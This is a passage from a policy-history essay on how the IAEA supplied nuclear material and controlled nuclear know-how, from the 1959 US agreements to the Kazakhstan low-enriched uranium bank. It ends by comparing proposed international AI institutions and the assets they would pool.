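The annex defines a supply agreement as one made after the amendment took effect, or an earlier one "as mutually agreed". The arrangements with Mexico and Yugoslavia dated from 1974, so the new consent rights applied to them only if the governments accepted those rights. The rewritten guarantee covers everything transferred under the agreement, regardless of date, but the agency made that promise, and a state that received uranium in the 1960s had not signed it.

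The fallback safeguards also depended on which agreements each recipient had signed. In 1974 Porter told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States kept a "residual right" to apply its own safeguards if anyone revoked a three-way agreement with the IAEA. At the hearing in February 1975 Representative John Anderson asked whether the United States could step in if IAEA inspections proved inadequate in Yugoslavia and Mexico, as it could in Israel. "We do not," Friedman answered. "It is strictly an IAEA system." Porter was probably describing agreements that had replaced American safeguards under a bilateral agreement, and neither Yugoslavia nor Mexico had such a bilateral agreement. Section I of the annex required a fallback in new supply agreements with states without nuclear weapons.

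The right to demand return comes from the same kind of bilateral arrangement. The United States can stop cooperating with a recipient state and require it to return whatever it received under the supply agreement, including equipment and facilities, if the state carries on a nuclear activity outside safeguards, refuses inspection, breaks its supply agreement, explodes a nuclear device or seriously violates a safeguards agreement. In practice, a reactor would be hard to ship back.

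When Friedman told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1975 that the United States could withdraw its material if a country threw out the inspectors, Anderson replied, "If they would give it to us." Friedman said he would hate to postulate that situation. Anderson's point still applies to the annex. A written right of return has little force against a government that has decided to build a bomb, though it has more against one that wants to keep its reactors running, because the United States can refuse to send the next load of fuel. That threat was strongest when few other countries sold enrichment, but by 1974 the Soviet Union and France were competing for the same customers.

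### What the agency owned and controlled

The agreement neither transfers title to the agency nor rules out a transfer. Some clauses, such as the one about leases, suggest that the United States would still own the material after delivery. The clause allowing the United States to buy plutonium from agency projects suggests otherwise, since it would not need to buy what it already owned. In practice the agency was not usually the buyer. Friedman told the 1974 hearing that the AEC had negotiated directly with Mexico and that Mexico would sign the contract. The agency's agreement was the "umbrella" that made the contract legal.

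By then the AEC often had no uranium of its own to transfer. John Erlewine explained that under these contracts the customer supplied the uranium and the AEC sold only enrichment. The United States could still attach the same kinds of condition to the enriched product as to uranium from its own stocks. Title mattered little even where the government did own the fuel. Israel leased the fuel for its research reactor and bought it in 1973, but it still needed American approval before anyone could reprocess it, because the controls came from its agreement with the United States.

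The agency had almost no custody of American material. "The agency has not 1 cubic foot of storage space," Hosmer said in 1974, and Porter agreed. The agency had no depots, so the Statute's guarantees about guarding them had no practical effect.

The agency's power to allocate was greater, at least for the original 5,070 kg. In 1959 the United States promised to deliver that uranium to any member the agency named, and kept no veto. A hostile supplier could have drawn out the delivery talks, but the promise did transfer a decision that American officials would otherwise have made. For power-reactor fuel the agency had much less say. When Senator Montoya complained that the United States was selling through "an international broker", Friedman and Porter both denied that the agency was one. The agency had asked possible suppliers whether they wanted Mexico's business, the Board had approved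 the supply agreement, and the AEC had then dealt with the customer. Gerald Tape, the American representative to the IAEA, called the agreement "a route by which one can arrange for supply". The 1980 amendment provides that the agency "may act as an intermediary" if a member asks, a role close to the one Montoya had described.

According to Obama, the agreement today mainly enables exports to members' reactors, and the agency itself receives small samples for safeguards and research. The agency holds those samples, but under the amended Article V it needs American consent to transfer anything it received for its own use. Small quantities that it sends to members for safeguards work can be exempt from inspection, up to a total of one effective kilogram (a unit weighted by the type and enrichment of the material). These quantities remain subject to the agreement wherever they are, until both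 parties agree that they have been used up, diluted beyond use or become practically impossible to recover.

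## Know-how, equipment and staff

The conditions the United States attached to uranium it sent abroad depended on inspectors being able to track the uranium. Inspectors cannot inventory know-how, and a government cannot take it back after sharing it. Congress therefore handled knowledge separately from material, sorting knowledge into categories and deciding in advance who could receive each one.

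### What members must tell the agency

Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, each member "should" make available whatever information it judges would be helpful to the agency. The article does not list what a member may withhold, but a government can withhold weapons data, commercial data or anything else by relying on its own judgement of what would help. The only firm duty is on members that receive agency help, which "shall" hand over the scientific information that results from the assisted project.

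The agency must assemble the information it receives under Article VIII and make it available in an accessible form. Anything a member reported was therefore meant for all the other members, which included the Soviet Union from the start. This made the agency poorly suited to receiving secrets, though it worked well for published papers.

Because Article VIII leaves disclosure to each government, it does not conflict with American secrecy law and so does not override any of it.

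### Restricted Data

Congress defined Restricted Data, the legal category of nuclear secrets, as "all data" on certain subjects, so a document can fall under it without an official marking it secret. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them. The category includes the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, so it covers ordinary power reactors. The AEC therefore had to release reactor engineering data before it could teach the subject freely to foreigners.

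Like the 1946 Act, the U.S. Code's current *Policy of Commission* bars exchanges of Restricted Data until there are international safeguards against destructive use, but it makes an exception for whatever section 144 allows. The IAEA's Statute provided for international safeguards, but they covered the agency's projects and not the nuclear powers' weapons programmes, so they hardly met this condition.

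Section 144, printed in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, now has four routes. Each requires an agreement for cooperation under section 123.

| Route | Who may receive the data | What the data may cover |
|---|---|---|
| 144 a | Another nation | Civilian reactors, refining, production of special nuclear material, safety; no weapon design |
| 144 b | Another nation or a regional defence organisation | Defence plans, training, enemy capabilities, compatible delivery systems |
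| 144 c, added in 1958 | Another nation; for weapons data, one that has already made substantial progress on weapons | Atomic weapons and military reactors |
| 144 d, added in 1994 | Another nation | Control of fissile material and weapons, verification of treaties, standards for classification |

None of these routes names an international agency. However, section 124, on the international pool, lets the president use the first route, section 144 a., to cooperate with a group of nations. In principle, he could have offered the IAEA secret data on enrichment. But the agreement for cooperation with the agency excludes Restricted Data. It also excludes "sensitive nuclear facilities" and their major critical components, according to Obama's message in the Congressional Record.

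The message does not give a reason, but several are likely. Section 123 requires the other party to keep Restricted Data from unauthorised people, while the agency had a duty to circulate information and recruited its staff from many countries, including Soviet allies. The United States treated its own allies differently. Its mutual defence agreement with Britain took effect in August 1958, a month after Congress added the weapons route. In May 1959, the month it signed its agreement with the IAEA, it also signed mutual defence agreements with Canada, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Turkey and West Germany. When Congress opened a route in 1994 for data needed to verify treaties, it again named only nations, although IAEA inspectors do much of the verifying.

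### Sensitive nuclear technology

A good deal of useful knowledge about enrichment is neither secret in the legal sense nor published. The annex to the IAEA's *Second Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* (1980) deals with this middle category, which it calls sensitive nuclear technology. The term covers information that is not available to the public and is important to designing, building, operating or maintaining four kinds of plant:

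- uranium enrichment plants
- plants that reprocess used fuel
- heavy water plants (heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium)
- plants that make fuel containing plutonium

The United States can add other information to the category if it does so before the transfer. The definition includes information "incorporated in equipment or facilities", so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by shipping an enrichment machine without its drawings. Anyone able to take the machine apart could learn much of what the drawings show.

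An older definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), covers only the first three kinds of plant and expressly excludes Restricted Data, which has its own rules. The annex is wider because it also covers plutonium fuel plants and allows the list to be extended.

A supply agreement transfers enrichment know-how only if it specifically provides for it, so a typical agreement for research reactor fuel transfers none. An official who wants to share such know-how has to write the permission into the text, where other agencies and the recipient's neighbours can object. This default takes no effort to maintain, and it guards against the most common kind of mistake, a broad clause on technical assistance that someone later interprets generously.

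### Private engineers and companies

The government could refuse to share its nuclear know-how, but American companies and engineers had much of it too. Section 57 b of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids anyone to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without permission. Under the Act, producing special nuclear material includes making new material, and a reactor fuelled with uranium makes plutonium. An engineer therefore needs permission to help design a foreign power station, as well as to help with an enrichment plant.

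Permission can come in two ways. The first is a specific authorization under an agreement for cooperation. Until 1978, when Congress added the word "specifically", the law referred only to activity "under" such an agreement. The second is an authorization from the energy secretary, who must find that the activity will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The secretary needs the State Department's concurrence and must consult the Defense and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2004 Congress extended the ban to cover development as well as production.

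The Energy Department administers the second route through Part 810, a regulation that controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance (Federal Register, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, 2015). For most reactor technology, whether a company needs prior approval depends on the destination. Companies may export to listed destinations without it, but they must report those exports. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counted 51 such destinations after adding Thailand in April. A 2024 law requires the department to review the list at least every five years and to consider grounds other than an agreement for cooperation when deciding whether to list a country.

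The *Generally Authorized Destinations* list in the Code of Federal Regulations includes the IAEA itself. A separate rule in the Code, *Generally authorized activities*, covers the agency's full-time employees and other people whose IAEA work the State or Energy Department has sponsored or approved. An American on the agency's staff can therefore advise a member state on the safety of its research reactor without asking Washington for permission each time.

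The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities requiring specific authorization* requires anyone transferring sensitive technology to any foreign country or entity, including Britain and the IAEA, to get the secretary's specific authorization. It requires the same approval for a list of activities that includes reprocessing, heavy water production and the development of production reactors. The general permission for IAEA employees does not cover these transfers or activities. Under the Code's *Restrictions on general and specific authorization* (2022), neither kind of authorization covers classified information or work that a person knows is meant to help build a nuclear explosive.

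The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule* (2015) notes that Part 810 requires no authorization for information already in the public domain, but does apply to transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States. An engineer in Ohio can therefore export technology by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

### Papers, courses and laboratories

American officials were generous with what these restrictions did not cover. The progress report for July 1958 to June 1959, which Lay forwarded to the National Security Council, contains figures for most of it.

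The largest release of information came at a UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in September 1958. Americans wrote more than a third of the 2,135 papers and gave more than twice as many talks as the Soviet delegation, which gave 99. About 100,000 people saw the American exhibit, where scientists ran full-sized reactors and fusion devices that they had built themselves. The United States wanted the IAEA to become the channel for exchanging fusion research freely. It also wanted the agency to sponsor later conferences, an idea that other delegations at Geneva disliked.

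Training was mostly bilateral. The AEC had opened ten courses or training arrangements to foreigners, with room for 424 people at a time, and 1,021 had used them. It had arranged individual programmes for over 800 more since 1956, and 238 foreigners were working or training at its installations on 30 June 1959. The IAEA's fellowship scheme was much smaller, with roughly 300 applications from about 30 countries. Most applicants wanted to study in the United States, and the AEC worried about having to admit some people from the Soviet bloc to its laboratories. The Soviet government apparently shared this concern, because the institutes it offered to IAEA trainees had no direct connection with its atomic energy programme.

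The United States had given nineteen countries $350,000 each towards a research reactor. This flat grant covered nearly half of South Vietnam's $750,000 project and about 8% of Sweden's $4.3 million project. A newer programme had approved fifteen smaller grants to twelve countries for laboratory equipment, totalling $1,363,000.

The agency received much less equipment than its members did. The United States had offered to support a reactor for the agency, but Austria planned to let the agency use an Austrian reactor, and the agency postponed the project. The United States then moved most of the money to building and equipping a central analytical laboratory in Vienna, mainly for the agency's health and safeguards work. The money therefore helped the agency inspect nuclear material held by others. The United States also sent experts to the agency's panels and symposia, and the agency sent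 advisory missions to members that wanted to use radioisotopes.

### Lending staff

The agency also benefited from having experts on its payroll, but a federal scientist who resigned to go to Vienna risked a pension and a career. Congress addressed this in section 6 of its *International Atomic Energy Agency Participation Act* (1957). Employees who joined the agency with their department's approval kept their federal retirement and life insurance coverage for up to three years. They had to pay both their own and the government's share of the pension contributions, so the arrangement cost the Treasury very little.

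An employee who left the agency in good standing could also apply for reinstatement, and his department then had thirty days to give him his old post or one of equal seniority, status and pay. He had to apply within ninety days of leaving and within three years of joining, so someone who stayed the full three years had to decide before leaving. Presidential appointees and elected officials received the pension and insurance rights but no right to their old jobs.

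Unlike the American delegates, who voted as the president instructed, an American scientist on the agency's staff could not take instructions even from his own government. Congress supported that independence with job security. But section 6 sets aside other laws only on retirement, insurance and reinstatement, so the rules on Restricted Data still governed what he could share in Vienna.

### Where the line ran

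The United States readily supplied published knowledge, people and equipment, but withheld knowledge of how to make fissile material. The AEC's ten courses and arrangements fit this pattern, as their titles mention reactor operation, reactor hazards, radioisotopes, uranium mining and a nuclear-powered merchant ship, but not enrichment or reprocessing. The programme that John McCone, the AEC's chairman, proposed to the agency's General Conference in 1958 also fits. He wanted the agency to train people, write safety codes, survey types of power reactor and distribute scientific information, all of which concerned using nuclear material rather than producing it.

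The United States also benefited commercially from its generosity with reactor technology. According to the progress report, the country's "liberal technological information policy" and the growth of its industry turned British companies towards American partners. The British government would not freely share commercially sensitive data that it had developed with public money, because it normally sold such data at home. American generosity was therefore partly marketing, and a country with less to sell might have been less open.

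The United States applied the rule more strictly to the agency than to its own allies. In the twelve months covered by the same report, it gave "substantial technical advice" to Eurochemic, a plant in Belgium that a group of European governments was designing to reprocess used fuel. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, so this was help with obtaining bomb material, however peaceful the purpose. Section 144 a also allows the government to give an individual country secret data on producing special nuclear material. The rule is best read as a limit on what an open international body could receive, while governments that Washington trusted could receive more.

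The line between using nuclear material and producing it was also never very firm, since a reactor does both. The progress report mentions, without expressing concern, that Canada was giving India technical help with a large research reactor and that the United States had provided the heavy water. The United States did not share the process for making heavy water. India later used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

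## What was supplied, and why the pool stayed small

The IAEA's Statute lists arranging for one member to supply another first among the agency's functions, and at least seven of its 23 articles deal with supply. From August 1959, when the agency's agreement with the United States came into force, any member with an approved project could ask the agency for American uranium. Few did, and most of those wanted a few kilograms or less for research. Countries that needed more nearly always asked the United States directly.

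### One delivery, from request to fuel

In 1961 Yugoslavia wanted a Triga Mark II, a small American reactor for training and research, for the Jožef Stefan institute in Ljubljana. It had no agreement for cooperation with the United States, so it applied to the agency. IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Yugoslavia* (1961) reproduces the two agreements that resulted. The route they set out has seven steps:

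1. Yugoslavia asked the agency for help in getting the reactor and its fuel, and the Board of Governors approved the project on 7 April 1961.
2. On 4 October the AEC, the agency and Yugoslavia signed a supply agreement in Vienna. The agency and Yugoslavia also signed a project agreement, in which the agency undertook to ask the United States to permit the export of the reactor itself.
3. The AEC released enriched uranium, as uranium hexafluoride (the compound that enrichment plants work with), to the American manufacturer that Yugoslavia had chosen.
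4. The manufacturer made the fuel elements and certified the quantity and enrichment of the uranium in them. All three parties could check the figures and had to agree on them. If they could not agree within thirty days, any of them could ask for a laboratory to decide as umpire.
5. Yugoslavia hired a carrier to take the fuel to San Francisco, where the AEC handed it over to the agency or, if the agency preferred, directly to Yugoslavia.
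6. Title passed to the agency when the shipment left American jurisdiction, and then "immediately and automatically" to Yugoslavia.
7. Yugoslavia paid the agency and the agency paid the AEC, each within sixty days of receiving an invoice, at the AEC's published price.

The fuel was about 13 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, containing about 2.6 kg of uranium-235. It cost about $33,000, at $2.547 a gram. Another 5 g, enriched to more than 90%, went into three fission counters, which detect neutrons. The AEC agreed to decide by the end of 1961 whether Yugoslavia would get any of the uranium free, out of the annual American gift to the agency.

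The agency owned the uranium only for the instant before ownership passed to Yugoslavia. The clause presumably made the sale a transfer to the agency, as Congress had authorised, without requiring the agency to store anything. After the handover in San Francisco, the agency was responsible to the AEC for the uranium, Yugoslavia had the same responsibility to the agency, and the AEC had no responsibility.

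The controls on Yugoslavia were light. It promised not to use the reactor, the fuel or any plutonium they produced to further a military purpose. It also had to tell the agency in advance if it wanted to process the fuel, send it abroad or put other fuel in the reactor. But the agency applied its safeguards in what the project agreement calls "a nominal manner", and could exempt the reactor after one inspection at start-up. This was reasonable for so little uranium. By the formula Lawrence Hafstad proposed in 1954, a one-kiloton explosion would take about 31 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, and the reactor was getting 13 kg.

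The IAEA's 1968 circular of the same title confirms that Yugoslavia received the fuel. The institute had raised the reactor's power to 250 kilowatts in 1964, and it now wanted four more fuel elements containing 764 g of uranium, worth about $1,600 at the AEC's price. The Board still had to approve the request, and the AEC, Yugoslavia and the agency then signed a new contract over three weeks in Vienna and Belgrade. The Board simplified the process in 1968 by letting the Director General arrange small supplies for research without asking it first. In December 1970, according to the IAEA's 1971 circular, the three parties signed a five-year contract for the Ljubljana reactor that allowed up to 23,750 g of uranium enriched to 20%.

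The IAEA's 1975 circular describes two later amendments. In 1972 the parties replaced the 23,750 g of uranium with 4,800 g of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to as much as 70%. The amount of uranium-235 hardly changed, because 23,750 g of uranium at 20% contains 4,750 g of it, but the new fuel was much closer to bomb material. Hafstad's formula gives about 3.7 kg as the minimum amount of 70% enriched uranium for a one-kiloton explosion, and the new allowance came to nearly 7 kg of uranium. In 1974 the parties agreed that Yugoslavia could buy the uranium directly from the manufacturer. American companies had been allowed to own enriched uranium since 1964, so the government no longer had to be the seller.

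According to the IAEA's 1974 circular, the agency also suspended the project agreement's safeguards that year because Yugoslavia had accepted safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Yugoslavia took everything the agreements allowed, the reactor used about 7.5 kg of uranium-235 between 1961 and 1975, or 0.15% of the American offer.

### Japan, the Congo and two power stations

The agency's first delivery of reactor material was three tons of natural uranium that Japan wanted for a research reactor. The agency invited tenders, and Canada, not the United States, supplied the uranium free. The IAEA admitted in its bulletin in 1959 that the procedure was rather ad hoc. Agency safeguards began with these three tons, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) by David Fischer, who had helped to negotiate the Statute and worked at the agency until 1981.

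The Congo, which became independent in 1960, also used the American route. *International Agreements for Cooperation*, the record of a 1962 congressional hearing, includes a letter of 25 June about a contract between the AEC, the agency and the Congo. Members also sometimes gave equipment through the agency, and West Germany donated training reactors to Argentina and Mexico.

Mexico was the first country to ask the IAEA for power-reactor fuel, in the early 1970s. John Erlewine, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1974 that Mexico preferred international bodies as a matter of policy because it feared that an agreement with one government would oblige it to make agreements with others. He said Mexico was not especially worried about dealing with the United States.

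The committee heard conflicting accounts of the rival French and Soviet offers to Mexico. Abraham Friedman of the AEC said that neither country was offering to supply anyone through the agency. Dwight Porter contradicted him, describing a "very heated competition" for the Mexican business. Porter had been in Vienna during the talks, so he is the better witness. The competition benefited Mexico, although Mexico could have written to the US, French and Soviet governments itself.

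The IAEA Board approved the supply agreement for the first Mexican reactor in February 1974, and the AEC expected it to approve a similar one for Yugoslavia in June. Mexico was to buy the enrichment directly from the AEC once Congress had dealt with its ceiling on supply through the IAEA. Erlewine assured the committee that going through the IAEA was "the exceptional route" and that most countries found it easier to deal with Washington. Gerald Tape, the American representative, wanted to keep the route open because he could imagine projects that the United States would want to supply but would prefer to handle through an international body.

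Going through the agency did not protect Yugoslavia from a change in US policy, because the United States was still its only supplier and could stop supplying it. The United States later asked to revise the agreements on Yugoslavia's power station at Krško, apparently to strengthen the safeguards. In a proposed letter to Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, now held by the NRC, the Yugoslav foreign secretary recalls that the two governments had settled the supply of equipment in May 1977 and that the supply of fuel was still outstanding.

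### How much went through the agency

In 1973 the IAEA counted about 160 transactions over the previous six years, ranging from a few milligrams to several kilograms, but gave no total weight. If every transaction had been as large as the first load for Ljubljana, the total would have been about 416 kg of uranium-235, or 8% of the 5,140 kg that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had offered. The real total must have been far lower, because many of the deliveries were laboratory samples.

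The American gifts were small too. The United States had given the agency $50,000 worth of nuclear material every year since 1960, mostly research reactor fuel and material for neutron sources. At the prices in the Yugoslav contracts, $50,000 bought between 4 and 5 kg of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 20%, so all the gifts up to 1973 probably contained less than 70 kg of uranium-235. When the Director General asked the suppliers at the end of the 1960s whether they could offer more, the exchange showed that the material offered before 1960 was "still very largely intact".

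The sums that the United States set aside for direct supply were much larger:

| Item | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| First load of fuel for Ljubljana, 1961 | 2.6 kg |
| Everything the United States had sent abroad for peaceful uses by June 1959 | 286 kg |
| Offered to the agency by its three suppliers | 5,140 kg |
| Allocated to SENN, a single Italian power reactor, by 1962 | About 6,000 kg |
| Set aside for a joint power programme with Euratom | 30,000 kg |
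| Set aside for all foreign reactors by July 1957 | About 50,000 kg |

The last figure comes from the 1957 conference paper *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation* and presumably includes the 5,000 kg offered to the agency. The Euratom figures come from AEC testimony in 1962. Like the offer to the agency, they are amounts reserved for future use, and much of the uranium had not yet left the United States.

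The 286 kg in the report forwarded by Lay is the table's only figure for actual deliveries by every route. It is less than 6% of the American offer to the agency, so in mid-1959 little uranium was moving under the bilateral agreements either. Seventeen American-built research reactors were running abroad and sixteen more were under construction, and such reactors needed kilograms of uranium, not tonnes. The agency's pool was far more than enough for them but too small for a serious power programme. A. A. Wells of the AEC told the Joint Committee in 1962 that 8,000 or 9,000 kg would fuel one large power reactor for twenty years and leave a reasonable amount for research. The whole pool would probably not have kept one such reactor running for that long.

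The pool was therefore larger than research reactors needed and too small for power reactors. That explains why research reactors never used it up, but not why so few countries with research reactors used it at all, or why nobody enlarged it for power reactors before 1974.

### Why countries went elsewhere

The simplest explanation is that most potential customers had already made agreements with the United States. By the time the Statute came into force in July 1957, about forty countries had negotiated agreements for cooperation, including Guatemala, Lebanon and Thailand as well as Germany and Japan. Mexico and Yugoslavia, the two countries that later asked the agency for power-reactor fuel, are missing from the 1957 paper's list. *Bilateral Agreement Program*, an early American paper, describes agreements that allowed Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands to buy up to 500 kg of uranium-235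 each over ten years, which was ten times what the Soviet Union had offered the entire agency.

Going through the agency would not have saved money, because suppliers normally charged the same price either way and the agency added no fee. But a customer of the agency needed the Board's approval and two more agreements. For the four fuel elements in 1968, the officials' time spent on these steps must have cost more than the uranium was worth.

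Countries could switch to the IAEA when their bilateral agreements expired. In 1962, agreements with Brazil, Greece, Portugal, Thailand and the Republic of China (Taiwan) were about to run out. John Graham, an AEC commissioner, told the Joint Committee that the United States had tried to persuade these countries to work through the agency, and had extended their agreements for two years after the attempt failed. This is good evidence that the countries preferred to deal directly with the United States.

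The nudge was not very hard. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, had told the agency's General Conference in 1958 that the United States would in time make the agency its main channel for peaceful programmes. In the same period it gave its best terms to Euratom. For power stations in the joint programme, it offered:

- guarantees for ten years against the risk that fuel would cost too much to make or wear out too soon;
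- fuel at the price American companies paid, with payment deferred;
- a market for ten years for the plutonium the reactors made;
- long-term loans for part of the construction costs;
- reprocessing on the same terms as for American operators.

The two sides also planned to spend $100 million on joint research in the first five years, split equally. India and Spain soon asked for special incentives of their own. The agency could offer none of this, because Congress had given it only a reserved quantity of uranium at the list price and a small annual gift.

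Fischer concludes in his history that by promoting bilateral agreements so vigorously the United States "had bypassed the organization that it had done so much to create". He worked for the agency for over two decades and might be expected to take its side, but the AEC and the State Department also noted concern in their 1959 report that the bilateral agreements undercut the agency. They pointed out that most of the agreements predated it and expected no major change soon.

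Others blame the market. Fischer's *Looking back* (1987), an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, argues that Eisenhower had assumed nuclear material would be scarce and cheap nuclear power was close. By 1957 there was a glut of material and competitive nuclear power was still a long way off, so an agency store would have had few customers. Canada's gift of three tons to Japan fits this account. Enriched uranium fits it less well, because the United States had a near monopoly on sales and buyers depended on it even during a glut. But American plants had spare capacity throughout the 1960s, so buyers had little reason to worry about getting their share.

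Events in the early 1970s give limited support to the idea that a pool attracts customers when supplies are tight. Orders for nuclear power stations rose, spare enrichment capacity ran short, and the IAEA reported renewed interest in its role as an intermediary. Mexico and Yugoslavia then sought supplies through the agency. But only two countries did so, and oil prices rose and power reactors became commercially attractive at about the same time, which may also explain the demand.

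Resistance to inspection did less to keep the pool small than it seemed to at the time. The 1959 report said that a number of states seemed averse to agency safeguards or to working through the agency, and India led the opposition on the Board. But the bilateral agreements also had safeguards provisions. In 1959 American officials were still working out how to apply them, and Fischer says that some supplies came with no safeguards, so a state that wanted to avoid inspectors had some reason to avoid the agency in the late 1950s.

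But a state could accept the agency's inspectors without using the agency's uranium. In 1958 Japan announced that it was willing to let the agency take over the safeguards in its agreement with the United States, and the 1962 extensions contained language to help other countries do the same. The Soviet Union, which had been hostile to safeguards, changed its position in 1963. The agency's inspection work then grew, but it still supplied material in grams and kilograms. If safeguards had been the main obstacle, supply should have grown as well.

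It is harder to measure how far the suppliers' wish for control kept the pool small. The United States had given up any veto over which projects received its 5,070 kg, so American officials had a motive to do most of their business outside the agency. Yet in 1962 they were urging countries to use the agency, and in 1974 they asked Congress to lift the limit on supplying it, which suggests that they were not set on limiting the pool.

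In September 1968 a conference of states without nuclear weapons asked the IAEA to consider a fund of special fissionable materials, mainly for developing countries. The Director General wrote to France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which replied, in effect, that material would be available through the agency on the same terms as through bilateral channels. The agency's General Conference took note of the replies, and no fund followed. In September 1973 the Director General was still appealing to suppliers to provide enough uranium for power reactors in developing countries, under "less stringent conditions than at present".

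Uranium from the agency cost the same as uranium bought directly, took more paperwork to obtain, and came without loans or guarantees, so the pool could stay small without any supplier obstructing the agency. Its advantage was some political distance from the supplier, which mattered to Mexico and Yugoslavia, but most governments could do without it.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The agency acquired its own stock of uranium sixty years after the first supply agreements, buying it on the commercial market with donated money.

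Johan Rautenbach, the agency's legal adviser, set out the legal basis at the General Conference of 2006. His main point in *Roles of the Agency* is that the Statute already allowed the agency to own a stock of fuel, bought or donated, and to supply it to members for a charge, so nobody had to amend the treaty. The agency would need an agreement with the supplier and another with the recipient. A physical bank would also need agreements with the host country on safeguards, security, safety and possibly liability, and with neighbouring countries on transit.

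Rautenbach was most interested in who would decide on a request. The Statute lets the Board approve a project on various grounds, including "such other matters as may be relevant". He thought this phrase allowed the Board to require that a state had kept its non-proliferation promises and had lost its normal supply for political reasons. The Board could apply these criteria to each request, but he preferred that it fix them in advance and leave the decision to the Director General. A country would come to the bank because politics had cut off its fuel, and the same politics could influence a Board vote. He also suggested treating the whole bank as a single agency project, so that the Board could approve most of the requirements once and each request would raise only the remaining questions.

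In December 2010 the IAEA Board decided to establish the low-enriched uranium (LEU) bank as a supplier "of last resort", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA buys LEU for fuel bank*. The agency and Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to put it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which is in the east of the country and had handled nuclear material for more than sixty years.

The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The IAEA says this covers the full cost. *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (EEAS, 2019), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, puts the EU's share at more than €24 million. Kazakhstan also contributed in kind by hosting the bank.

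The United States had once offered 98.6% of the uranium in the agency's pool, but this time it contributed money, which was much easier to give. In November 2018 the agency signed contracts with Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state uranium company, and Orano of France. Neither seller needed an American export licence for its own uranium, so the ceiling on American supply did not apply. Presumably, neither did the consent rights that the United States attaches to nuclear material it exports.

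The bank's uranium arrived in two shipments, 32 cylinders from Orano on 17 October 2019 and 28 from Kazatomprom on 10 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). The second shipment had been through a Russian enrichment plant, and the IAEA needed an agreement with Russia to move uranium across its territory. The bank was meant to protect countries from political interruptions to their fuel supply, but it relied on a good deal of cooperation from Russia, itself a major supplier.

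The cylinders hold about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. If all of it is enriched to 5%, the top of the usual range for reactor fuel, it contains about 4,500 kg of uranium-235, a little less than Eisenhower offered in 1956. The IAEA says the uranium could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years.

The IAEA owns the uranium at the bank, but a national company, the Ulba plant, has custody of it. IAEA (2019) calls the project one of the agency's most ambitious since 1957. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*, the plant owns and manages the 880-square-metre warehouse where the uranium is stored. The plant also has the main responsibility for safety and security, while the agency decides whether anyone gets the uranium. Under the 1959 agreements, the agency had almost no power except to allocate material, so the bank gives it title and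 a physical stock for the first time.

A member can ask for uranium from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way, and it meets the agency's other conditions. The bank therefore does not help a country that only wants a better price or more independence from its supplier, the advantages that supply through the agency had offered Mexico in 1974. These limits keep the bank from competing with commercial sellers.

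The countries that enrich uranium kept their own arrangements. Enerdata's *IAEA and Kazakhstan agreed build low enriched uranium bank* lists a guaranteed reserve that Russia holds at Angarsk and a British guarantee of enrichment services, both with the agency's approval, and a separate reserve that the United States runs. In each case the supplier keeps control of the material or service until someone needs it, as in the American, Soviet and British offers of 1959.

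Nobody seems to have needed the bank so far. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, published no later than 2025, quotes the Ulba plant as saying there had been no requests since December 2019.

The bank may be serving its purpose even though its reserve is unused. The NTI (2019) expected it to let countries invest in nuclear power without paying for their own enrichment plants, and a reserve can reassure a country that never uses it, as fire insurance does. Testing this would require finding a government that considered building an enrichment plant and dropped the idea because of the bank. The lack of requests does not show whether the bank is working this way, because there would also be no requests if commercial suppliers were reliable enough to make it unnecessary.

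## Which AI assets could be supplied in this way

People who propose an AI body with a supply role like the IAEA's usually describe its committees, standards and inspections in more detail than the assets that states or companies would hand over. The assets they name range from money to trained models, and some fit the legal pattern of 1954 to 1959 much better than others.

### What the proposals would pool

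*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A panel of experts would report on the benefits and risks of AI, and a standards organisation would set safety rules and perhaps monitor compliance. Neither would need much beyond staff and money. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop strong AI systems and distribute them to countries that could not build their own. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and buy access or technology from companies.

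Ho and colleagues compare the Collaborative with the IAEA's uranium bank and with the international authority that the United States proposed in 1946. A body that signs contracts with AI companies is much closer to the bank, which bought from willing sellers, than to the 1946 authority.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed four institutions for frontier AI, the largest and most capable models. Governments would regulate the biggest training runs, the computations that produce a model. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, monitor compliance and promote access. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models in a public-private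 partnership.

Access to chips is the incentive in all four, but the International AI Agency would not own or allocate chips. It would help decide which states were eligible to buy them. This resembles the condition on safeguards that the United States added to its IAEA agreement in 1980.

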